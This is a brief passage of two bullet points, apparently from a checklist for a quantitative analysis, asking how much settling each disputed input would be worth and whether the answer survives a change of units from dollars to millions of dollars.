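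- how much it would be worth to settle each disputed input;
- whether the answer stays the same after switching from dollars to millions of dollars.
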